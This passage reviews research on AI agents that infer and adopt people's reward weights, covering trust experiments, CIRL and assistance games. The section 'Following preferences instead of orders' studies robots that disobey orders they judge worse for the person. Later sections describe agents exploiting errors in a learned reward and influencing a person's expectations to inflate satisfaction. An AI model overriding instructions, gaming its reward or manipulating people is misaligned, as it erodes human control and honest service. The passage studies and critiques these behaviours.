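### Why the agent can plan with the mean

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward function, E[R]. The loss of a policy π is again V*(R) − V^π(R). The proof works as follows:

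1. A fixed policy visits each state some expected number of times, with later visits discounted. These numbers depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward function.
2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward times its number of visits, so the value is linear in the reward.
3. Averaging a linear function gives the same result as applying it to the average. The policy's expected value over the posterior is therefore its value under E[R], and the optimal policy for E[R] maximises it.
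4. The expected loss is E[V*(R)] − E[V^π(R)]. The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises expected value also minimises expected loss.

The agent can therefore solve one MDP instead of evaluating every policy under every candidate reward. In the earlier example with four candidate weights, the expected loss per site after one rejection was 0.14 from never using the armoured robot and 3.1 from always using it. The mean weight of 0.41 gives the difference directly, since 17 × 0.41 − 10 is about −3.0.

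Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, including taking the largest loss. Their proof holds for any single starting state and for the sum over states, but not for the expected largest loss. A policy can do slightly worse on average from one starting state and still lower the expected largest loss, if its losses from that state occur under the same reward functions as larger losses from other states.

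The mean also depends on the scale of each candidate's rewards. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten gives its preferences ten times as much influence on the mean, although choices alone can't determine that scale when κ is unknown. The search mission avoids this problem because the two weights add up to 1.

### Wrong posteriors, bad cases and further learning

The theorem guarantees minimum loss only in expectation under the agent's posterior, so it gives no protection if that posterior is wrong. For example, the person with w = 0.8 thinks threats are half as likely as the drone reports. After 40 of this person's unaided choices, the agent estimates w at about 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the drone is right, using the robot is better for this person by 1.2 at a site with a threat probability of 0.4, but the agent recommends going in without it and is almost certain this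 is right.

Even with the right posterior, minimising the average loss may not be what the person or the designer wants. Suppose the agent gives w = 0.5 a probability of 90% and w = 0.9 a probability of 10%, and all the remaining sites have a threat probability of 0.7. If the person follows the advice, the losses per site are:

| Advice | Loss if w = 0.5 | Loss if w = 0.9 | Expected loss | Average of the worst 5% |
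|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go in without the robot | 0 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Always use the robot | 1.5 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

The mean weight is 0.54, so the adaptive learner recommends going in. A risk-averse agent could minimise a weighted sum of the last two columns, and would recommend the robot if it put more than about 18% of the weight on the worst cases. If it considered only the worst cases, it would do better by recommending the robot at only 78% of the sites, which limits the loss to about 1.17 per site for either value of w. For any single value of w, at least one of the two simpler policies does at least as well as this mixture.

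Risk aversion gives unlikely candidate reward functions more influence over the agent's choices, so the prior matters more. If an agent gave w = 0.9 a small probability only because nobody had ruled it out, it would still recommend the robot often, which would leave most people noticeably worse off.

The theorem also assumes that the agent commits to a policy now. If 20 such sites remain and the person follows the advice, going in without the robot has a total expected loss of 10.6. It would therefore be worth accepting a loss of up to 10.6 to learn the person's weight first, for example by asking them. A planner that replaces the posterior with its mean assigns no value to this information.

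### Good advice can need a finer estimate than scoring past advice

An estimate good enough for scoring past advice can still be too rough for choosing the next recommendation, because the dividing line for w moves with the threat probability. The following comparison isn't from any of the papers, but it follows from the costs that Bhat and colleagues use.

Suppose the true w is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.55. Both are above 0.5, so the agent scores every past recommendation correctly. The table shows the advice it would give for only the next site.

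| Threat probability | Better action for w = 0.75 | Advice based on 0.55 | Loss from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Go in without the robot | Go in without the robot | 0 |
| 0.4 | Use the robot | Go in without the robot | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Use the robot | Go in without the robot | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | Use the robot | Use the robot | 0 |

The advice is wrong at every threat probability between about 0.33 and 0.82. In this range the agent correctly records many of its recommendations as failures, but it keeps making them because the estimated weight still favours going in. A non-adaptive learner with the same estimate would choose advice using its own weights, so the error would affect its recommendations only through its predictions of the person's choices and trust.

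Those predictions also require a more precise estimate of w than the scores do. At a threat probability of 0.7, the agent expects this person to use the robot 34% of the time when they decide alone, but the true figure is 94%. For some people, the advice is less sensitive to errors in the estimate than the score is. If the true w were 0.45 and the estimate 0.55, the agent would score its advice wrongly whenever there was a threat, but would still give the right advice at every threat probability below 0.82.

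### Why successful adoption can slow learning

As the estimate improves, the person agrees with the advice more often and usually trusts it more, because more of it succeeds. An acceptance can favour one weight over another by at most 1/t, so each agreement becomes weaker evidence as trust rises. This loop is also an inference from the model, not a result in the papers.

Suppose the person's w is 0.75 and the estimate has reached 0.70. At a threat probability of 0.7, both weights favour using the robot. With trust at 0.9, 40 acceptances in a row at such sites would favour 0.75 over 0.70 by a factor of only 1.3. By the standard large-sample measure of information, each choice at this trust level gives about a quarter as much information about w as a choice with trust at 0.6, and about a tenth as much as an unaided choice.

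The remaining error matters at a threat probability of 0.4, where the agent recommends going in but the person would be better off by 0.5 with the robot. At a trust of 0.9, the person rejects this advice 6.2% of the time. An agent that believes w is 0.70 expects a rejection rate of 4.5%, so it would need many such sites to notice the difference.

Larger errors in the estimate are easier to correct because they also damage trust. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent would recommend going in at a threat probability of 0.7, and 70% of these recommendations would fail by the person's standards. If trust starts at 0.90 (α = 90, β = 10), one failure lowers it to 0.75 under the increments from Guo's simulation. The chance that the person rejects the same advice then rises from 9% to 23%, and each rejection is strong evidence that the estimate is too low.

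The agent could avoid most of the information loss by sometimes asking the person to choose before it gives its advice.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An agent can also pursue the person's reward without first settling on a single estimate of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this approach in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), their version of the assistance game. The human and robot share the reward R(state, human action, robot action; θ). The human knows the parameters θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over them.

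"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden from the robot. In the best pair of policies, the robot's action needs to depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's probability distribution over θ. Because the robot takes that distribution into account when planning, it can choose an action that has a lower immediate reward but gives it useful information.

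A small example shows why the human may also want to give up some immediate reward. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they earn 1.02, but a robot that interprets this as ordinary expert behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, they earn 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

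In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a grid navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach the robot led to significantly lower regret and more accurate reward estimates than expert demonstrations did. The teaching demonstrations visited several rewarding areas, whereas the expert went straight to the best one and stayed there.

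Real people may not teach this way. The POMDP solution assumes that a designer can program both players to follow an agreed strategy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with people. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find near-optimal demonstration easier than optimal teaching, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns.

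Solving the POMDP also takes a lot of computation. Each of its actions includes a rule for what the human would do under every possible θ. With two human actions and 101 possible weights, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor without losing optimality. The method can also handle humans who are not perfectly rational.

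Another way to reduce the computation is to consider only a few kinds of people. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) groups recorded demonstrations into human types and learns one reward function for each type. The robot then plans with the new person's type as the hidden variable. This works only if the new person resembles one of the types.

*AssistanceZero* addresses much larger problems by combining methods for solving large games with models of human behaviour. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for an agent to list, while most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes that such algorithms perform well in experiments but don't guarantee that the players will learn the best joint strategy. Computing that strategy is intractable in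 general, even when both players want the same thing. For communication games, a subclass of assistance games, the paper proposes learning rules that make one player's strategy change more steadily than the other's, so the other can adapt.

### Learning how a person wants to contribute

The agent can also adopt the person's preferences as one part of a larger objective. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) give the example of a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person would rather handle the glassware themselves, and plates are easiest for the robot. The team's reward is the sum of a task reward, the robot's own reward and the person's reward for their own actions, and the robot has to learn only the last.

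Their Bayesian Learner uses an optimistic model of the person. In this model, the person values each action as if the robot were about to respond with the best matching action, then makes a Boltzmann choice based on those values. The robot updates its distribution b over the person's reward parameters θ and scores each of its own actions by

score(robot action) = Σ b(θ) P(human action | θ) Q(robot action, human action, b)

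where the sum runs over all reward parameters and human actions. Q is the long-term value of the two actions under the team's mean reward. The robot therefore uses the mean to value outcomes but keeps the full distribution to predict what the person will do. Its plan still ignores how later observations will change b.

The information-seeking version adds a bonus for actions that could help the robot learn. The robot and the person act at the same time, so the robot's action can't affect the person's current choice. The robot therefore looks one step ahead to the states that might follow and calculates how much its uncertainty would fall if the person then made the most informative choice available. The bonus switches off once the most probable reward functions all predict the same human action.

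Zhao and colleagues tested both versions in simulations of a decluttering task with three types of object. Heavy objects required both partners to choose the same action. The robot was given the four values in the person's reward function and had to learn which of 24 possible ways of matching them to actions was correct. When the simulated person made no random mistakes and fitted the optimistic model, both versions performed optimally in the later rounds. They did the same with a person who averaged over all possible robot actions, although neither version assumed this. When the person deliberately taught the robot, both versions did worse than a CIRL method that assumed such teaching.

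The information bonus didn't significantly improve performance. It made the robot less efficient in the first round or two, sometimes because the robot did nothing while it waited to learn.

In a pilot study, five people worked with four robots for three rounds each. In the last round, teams earned the following shares of the best possible reward:

| Robot | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
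| Information-seeking Bayesian Learner | 86% |
| Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Robot that learned one combined reward with standard IRL | 62% |
| CIRL robot that expected the person to teach | 48% |

The last result suggests that these participants didn't teach the way the CIRL robot's model predicted. But the study had five participants and no statistical tests, so it can't establish which model describes people best or whether the information bonus helped.

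### Switching among prepared policies

If planning takes too long during an interaction, the agent can do it beforehand. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, train a policy that takes the partner's reward parameters as an input. During training, the agent practises with simulated partners that have randomly chosen rewards. When it meets a new partner, it infers the partner's reward parameters and enters them into the policy, without further training.

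The agents also infer the partner's reward function without planning, by comparing the partner's actions with stored demonstrations whose reward functions they know. A candidate reward function becomes more probable if demonstrations with similar reward functions contain actions like the partner's in similar situations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated partners, including 11 in one scenario of the strategy game StarCraft. Agents using it averaged a reward of 2.31 there, compared with 2.07 for the best agent with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best agent that trained with many partners but could not infer their rewards. When a partner's reward changed in a predator–prey game, the agents adapted within 5 to 10 epochs.

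They argue that the agents need an unbiased estimate of the reward and that the most probable value isn't good enough, which fits Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. However, their supporting result applies as the number of demonstrations and observations grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate after a few choices. Entering the mean parameters into the policy gives the mean reward only if the reward is linear in those parameters. Some of their reward functions are neural networks, which generally aren't linear in their parameters.

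In the search mission, the agent could prepare an exact plan for each of 101 weights and switch plans whenever its estimate changed.

### When the two rewards only partly agree

An agent should not adopt the inferred reward when it has a legitimate objective of its own, like a car that has to yield to a pedestrian but still reach its destination. Mao and colleagues propose a method for this case with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent interacts with the other party and adjusts its estimate of their reward until the estimate explains their actions. In the outer loop, it adjusts its strategy to earn more of its own reward, allowing for how the other party will respond. The estimate is a single maximum-likelihood value, so the agent doesn't track uncertainty about the other party's reward.

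The table shows the learner's average total reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. The last column shows results for Kleine Büning and colleagues' cooperative method, which assumes that both parties have the same reward.

| Task | Both rewards known | Mao and colleagues | Assumes a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |
| StarCraft, fully cooperative | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
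| Robot and human finding their way | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |

Assuming a shared reward did no harm in the fully cooperative task, but it hurt performance when a robot and a simulated human had different goals. The human also did worse, scoring −38.09 instead of −13.16. The 7.59 in the first row is not evidence that the cooperative method was better there. The test computed both sides' strategies from the learned rewards, so the learner did not face the same opponent in each column.

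### Following preferences instead of orders

The argument for having an agent adopt the inferred reward is that people make mistakes, and an agent that knows what they want can correct them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward weights from the orders and takes the best action for those weights.

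With a correct model and independent steps, a robot that acts on the posterior mean provably never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The ordered action is always one of the robot's options, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better for the person. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. Otherwise, it does better than the obedient robot. In the long run, the benefit is larger for people who make more mistakes, but the robot also takes longer to learn what they want.

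The search mission illustrates the size of this benefit. At a threat probability of 0.7, a person with w = 0.9 and κ = 0.3 who decides alone fails to use the armoured robot 17% of the time, for an average loss of 0.90 per site. An agent that knew their weight and could act for them would prevent this entire loss. With κ = 1, the average loss from mistakes is only 0.03, so the agent could save almost nothing.

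The guarantee depends on which reward features the robot's model includes. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and still outperformed the one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. However, extra features give the agent more weights to learn from the few choices it sees in a short interaction.

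They also find a reason to use the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, instead of the posterior mean. A robot that uses this estimate takes the same actions even if it has the wrong κ, provided that it can freely rescale the weights, which the agent in the search mission cannot do. Such a robot also follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice.

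Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

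### Exploiting errors in the learned reward

An agent that optimises an inferred reward looks for the actions that score best under it, including actions that score well only because of an error. The more options it searches, the larger the errors it tends to find. Suppose several options are equally good and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 with two options, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred.

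If the agent has the right posterior and ranks options by their mean reward, the option it picks is on average as good as it expects, because the mean already accounts for uncertainty. Overestimation comes from estimates that ignore uncertainty and from models that leave something out. The error can be large. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy had a higher mean return under the learned reward than a competent player.

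A non-adaptive learner is less exposed to such errors because it chooses advice using weights set by its designers, though those weights can also be wrong. The search mission also limits the damage because the agent can only choose between two recommendations at each site, and the person can refuse them. If the agent could also control how fast the person drove between sites, a reward that covered only time and injuries from threats would favour driving as fast as possible. An inferred reward can therefore be adequate for choosing between two actions but dangerous as the objective of an agent with more control.

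### Whether the person's weights suit the task

Even a perfect estimate of a person's reward function may not be the right objective for a team. Bhat and colleagues argue that aligning an agent with a person may increase that person's reward, but that the person's values may not be the best ones for the task. In the two-site example, the adaptive learner reduced the person's expected loss to 4.2. Under the designers' weight of 0.7, however, its expected loss was 9.8, compared with 7.7 for the non-adaptive learner. Which loss matters more depends on who would be harmed, since the person suffers any injuries but a delay might put other people at risk.

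Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between complete alignment and none, particularly for people who are extremely averse to risk. The simplest version would average the two weights. If the person's w is 0.95 and the designers' is 0.6, the average is 0.775. The agent would then recommend the robot when the probability of a threat is above 0.29. The person's own threshold is 0.05, and the designers' is 0.67.

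Averaging the weights doesn't always produce a compromise in the advice. If the person's w is 0.3 and the designers' is 0.7, the average is 0.5, and the agent would recommend going in unprotected unless a threat was certain. The person would have chosen that anyway. With the designers' weight, the agent would recommend the robot at any threat probability above 0.43.

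## Experiments with people comparing the two uses

Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang compared fixed and adaptive agents in simulation, then tested all three kinds of agent with students at the University of Michigan.

### Simulated people

In the simulation, Bhat and colleagues gave every site in a mission the same chance of containing a threat. They paired people and agents with various combinations of weights and recorded the person's trust at the end. Trust rose when the weights roughly matched. When they didn't, trust still ended high if threats were rare, but fell if threats were common. The gap in trust between matched and mismatched pairs was larger with a threat probability of 0.7 than with 0.3.

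The way people score advice explains this. If an agent always advises a health-minded person to go in unprotected, the advice fails only at sites with a threat. With the starting trust (0.60) and increments from the earlier examples, trust after 40 such recommendations would be 0.55 if 12 sites contained threats and 0.23 if 28 did.

Trust was also low when both partners were extremely risk-averse, even though their weights matched, because the agent planned using expected rewards while the person judged outcomes. If both have w = 0.95, for example, the agent recommends the armoured robot at nearly every site. If 12 of the 40 sites had threats, the person would count 28 failures and their trust would again fall to 0.23. Adopting the person's weight could not have helped, because the agent already had it.

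They also compared an adaptive agent, which started with a uniform prior, to one whose weight stayed at 0.5, the mean of that prior. For simulated people with w below 0.5, trust did not clearly differ between the two agents. For those with w above 0.5, trust in the fixed agent fell as threats became more common, while trust in the adaptive agent stayed much higher. But the simulated people made choices and updated their trust with the same formulas that the agent used to model them, so these results could not show whether real people react this way.

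### Three missions for each participant

In the experiments by Bhat and Shi, each participant completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each agent. Participants didn't know which agent they had, and the order of the agents varied between participants. Each person's responses to the three agents could be compared, which matters because people differ a lot in how readily they trust.

The first experiment had 30 participants, and the agents started with the informed prior built from the 2022 data. The second had 24 participants and a uniform prior. The table shows the average results.

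| Measure | Prior | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Uniform | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Uniform | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Agreements with the advice (of 40) | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uniform | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
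| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | Informed | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| | Uniform | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Measured team performance | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uniform | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, only one of the seven measures differed significantly between agents. Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even slight adaptation may have made the agent harder to predict. Adaptation could also have added errors, because if a person's w is already close to the prior mean, an agent that responds to every mistake the person makes will sometimes move its estimate away from w. The result may also be due to chance. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, though these measures are related, so that figure is only a rough guide.

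The lack of a benefit is more informative than one might expect from a sample of 30. On a nine-question trust questionnaire scored out of 100, the adaptive learner averaged 68.3 and the non-learner 74.2. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics gives a 95% interval of −13 to +1 points for the adaptive learner's score minus the non-learner's. With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner was ahead by 26 points on the same questionnaire.

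In the second experiment, the adaptive learner did significantly better than both other agents on every measure of trust, on agreements, and on participants' intention to rely on it. Participants also felt less frustrated and thought they performed better with it.

The non-adaptive learner did hardly better than the non-learner, with average trust 0.03 higher and half an agreement more per mission. The same kind of calculation gives a range of −0.06 to 0.12 for the effect of estimation alone on average trust, and 0.10 to 0.30 for the further effect of adoption. A modest benefit from estimation is therefore possible, but adoption probably mattered more.

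Bhat and Shi don't report how often the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner gave different advice, so estimation may have left the advice nearly unchanged, or changed it in ways that participants didn't value. Under the model, some advice should change at the most dangerous sites. With w = 0.5 and the costs from the simulation, the non-adaptive learner prefers going in unprotected by only 0.5 at a threat probability of 0.9, compared with 4.5 at 0.1. Recommending the robot at 0.9 would therefore gain a cautious person's trust with little loss of reward.

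### The weights of the fixed agents

The significance of the adaptive learner's lead depends on the fixed weights of the other two agents. In a 2023 paper on 12 participants, Bhat and colleagues say they also used the uniform prior to set these weights, which implies w = 0.5. Bhat and Shi don't state the fixed weights in their experiments, but the second experiment probably also used 0.5, since it had the same prior and the simulation set the fixed weight to that value.

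This makes the comparison weak. With the simulation's costs, an agent with w = 0.5 almost always favours going in unprotected, which suits few people if most care more about health. In the earlier example, a mission of such advice lowered the trust of a person with w = 0.7 from 0.60 to 0.32, and the participants' trust in the non-learner ended at 0.33. The match is partly luck, because the example's initial trust and increments were illustrative, but it shows that an unsuitable fixed weight could be enough to explain the low trust.

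The first experiment supports this reading. Bhat and Shi describe its agents as already closely aligned with the participants, because the informed prior favoured health. The non-learner's average trust was 0.73, compared with 0.42 in the second experiment. This difference of 0.31 is larger than the 0.20 difference between the adaptive and non-adaptive learners under the uniform prior. A non-learner with suitable weights also earned at least as much trust as an adaptive learner that started from the uniform prior (0.65). Different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment, but both groups came from the same university and did the same task.

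Adopting an inferred weight worked better than keeping a weight that suited few of the participants, but not better than keeping one that suited most of them. The results therefore do not establish that adopting people's values builds trust in general.

Bhat and colleagues defend the 0.5 as what a designer might use without any other information. That's reasonable for a new task, but a designer could often get some easily. The participants set a slider between health and time before every mission. An agent could have used that setting as its weight instead of inferring one, but none of the three did. Bhat and Shi also don't report how close the inferred weights came to the slider settings, so their results don't show how accurate the inference was.

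A single weight would do worse in a more divided population. If half the people had w = 0.3 and the other half w = 0.9, the two groups would need opposite advice at every site with a threat probability above 0.11. Bhat and Shi likewise expect that adaptation may help in tasks where people's priorities are more balanced, even with an informed prior.

### Trust and performance

Bhat and Shi measured team performance as

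performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

where w is the preference that the participant reported before the mission. The differences between agents were not significant in either experiment. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a press release about the study, nevertheless claims that team performance improved when the robot adapted. Only the participants' perception of their performance improved significantly.

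Bhat and colleagues think the agents made little difference to performance because the screen already gave participants enough information to decide for themselves. On this account, people made similar choices with all three agents, and the adaptive learner got more agreement by learning to recommend what they would have done anyway. If so, the extra trust doesn't show that its advice was more useful. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the agreement itself raised trust and reduced workload.

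However, a non-significant difference doesn't establish that performance was the same, although Bhat and Shi imply this by describing it as maintained. Assuming that health starts at 100, an unprotected threat removes 5% of it, while deploying the robot uses 1% of the available time. For someone with w = 0.7, using the robot at one more site with a threat would raise the score by 3.2 points. The 5.7-point difference between the adaptive learner and the non-learner under the uniform prior therefore equals the effect of using the robot at fewer than two more such sites out of 23. The test statistics from the first experiment imply an uncertainty of about ±6 points for a difference of this kind, and the second experiment had fewer participants, so a small but real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

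The score depends on a preference, w, that participants reported again before each mission, so it can change even when the outcome doesn't. For example, a mission that ends with 80% of health and 30% of time left scores 65 if the participant reported w = 0.7, but 60 if they reported w = 0.6.

The score's penalties for an injury and a deployment also differ from those in the simulation, where both are 10. Under the score, someone with w = 0.5 should use the robot at any threat probability above 0.2. With equal penalties, that cutoff would imply a weight of 0.83. If the agents in the experiment used equal penalties, they would have inferred that a participant who was only trying to get a good score was extremely cautious, and the fixed agents' advice would have been poor even for people who weighted the two goals equally.

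Other experiments have found a similar gap between what people like and how well a team performs. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), objective productivity did not strongly predict which AI partner people preferred. People preferred partners that let them contribute meaningfully, and this didn't always reduce the team's performance. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) also reports that task performance may predict people's preferences only weakly.

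McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested something close to the missing slider condition. They trained AI partners whose behaviour people could set directly in a shared workspace task. With this control, participants found the partners more effective and enjoyable. This suggests that an agent can benefit from following a person's preferences without inferring them, although people may also enjoy being in control.

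### Sample and task

The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues and the second experiment by Bhat and Shi report on the same 24 people and give identical averages, so they count as one experiment. The 12 people in the 2023 paper may be among them, since that paper used the same kind of agents and the same uniform prior, and reports that the researchers were still collecting data.

Among those 12, average trust in the adaptive learner was significantly higher than in the non-learner, but not significantly higher than in the non-adaptive learner. For trust after the last site, the difference between the two learners narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). If the researchers added 12 more people to the same sample after seeing this trend, the usual significance tests would give false positives somewhat too often. This probably doesn't explain the later results, since both differences were clear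 with 24 people (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001).

All the participants were students at one university, with average ages of 21 to 23. The agent had two possible recommendations and one unknown weight, and everyone faced the same kind of risk. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that more research is needed to tell whether the findings apply to realistic tasks.

In the university's press release, Bhat says the next step is to drop the assumption of a fixed weight, since someone with little time left may start to take more risks. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that learns how the weights depend on the state of the mission. It achieved better trust and team performance than an agent that learned fixed weights, especially when missions covered more of the possible states. The researchers chose the risk levels to make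 a difference between the two agents easier to see, and they present the work as a starting point for a study with people.

Estimation may matter more when a robot has to coordinate with a person. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) simulated partners with unknown attitudes to risk. An agent that reasoned about these attitudes coordinated better than one that assumed its partner was rational. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also included people. The researchers trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking partners, then gave people either the right policy or the wrong one. The wrong policy significantly reduced the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed. But because the robot's whole policy differed, the study doesn't separate the value of predicting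 a partner from the value of pursuing what the partner wants.

### Robots that also explain themselves

In the search mission, the person learns about the agent's values only from its advice. The robots in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) inferred a person's values from feedback and gave that person more information by explaining their own plans.

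In their game, 135 participants each commanded three robot scouts that had to find a safe path across a map. The team had four goals, which were saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers assigned each participant a set of weights for these goals and didn't give it to the scouts. Each round worked as follows:

1. Every scout proposed a move, and the participant accepted or rejected each proposal.
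2. The scouts updated their estimate of the weights. They used the Boltzmann model and also assumed that people choose feedback that will help the scouts learn.
3. The scouts acted on the new estimate.

All the scouts therefore adopted the inferred values, as the adaptive learner does, but they kept a single maximum-likelihood estimate instead of a posterior. The three groups of 45 participants differed only in the explanations they received. One group saw only the proposals, another also read a sentence about each proposal's benefits, and the third was told the benefits, the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate was changing.

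Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It reached 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly. Since the scouts learned the same way in every group, the improvement must have come from more helpful feedback. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

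The explanations also helped people understand the scouts. During the game, participants who saw only proposals got no better at estimating the scouts' values, but both other groups did. Those with full explanations were the most accurate.

Yet trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people trusted the scouts because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes. The researchers had also assigned the participants' values, so a scout with the wrong priorities may have bothered them less than bad advice about their own preferences would. This result doesn't contradict the Michigan experiments, because no group had scouts that kept their own objective, but it shows that a more accurate estimate of someone's values doesn't automatically bring more trust. The researchers left the effect on task performance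 to future work.

Assigning the values let Yuan and colleagues check the scouts' estimates against a known answer. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 participants, separates the accuracy of a robot's belief about the reward from the robot's regret, the reward it loses by acting on that belief. This distinction would be useful in the search mission, where a small error in w can lose reward at one site while a large error loses none at another.

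### Influencing the person's reactions

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should not only adopt a person's values but also model how its actions change the person's trust, expectations and comfort, and try to influence those. They formulate this as a POMDP in which the person's internal state is hidden. The agent estimates that state from cues such as facial expressions and posture, and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule.

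The proposed reward has two parts, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction, and the agent has to balance them. For example, it might slow down to restore the person's trust. Satisfaction counts as a reward in itself here, whereas the agents in the search mission plan around trust only for its effect on later choices.

That creates a risk that Tsoi and colleagues call influential inseparability. An agent that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to do harm. They argue that agents influence people whether or not designers model it, so an explicit model at least makes it possible to design safeguards. But the proposal also gives the agent a direct incentive to use this influence. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that an agent might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. An agent that could also lower those expectations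 could increase satisfaction without doing the task any better. The Michigan results make this concern more concrete, because participants thought they were performing better although their measured performance had not significantly improved.

The evidence for the proposal is preliminary. In a case study, students took turns steering a four-legged robot and were told to do it either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people can judge competence from how a robot moves, but a person controlled the robot throughout, so the study didn't test an agent that adapts to people or tries to influence them.
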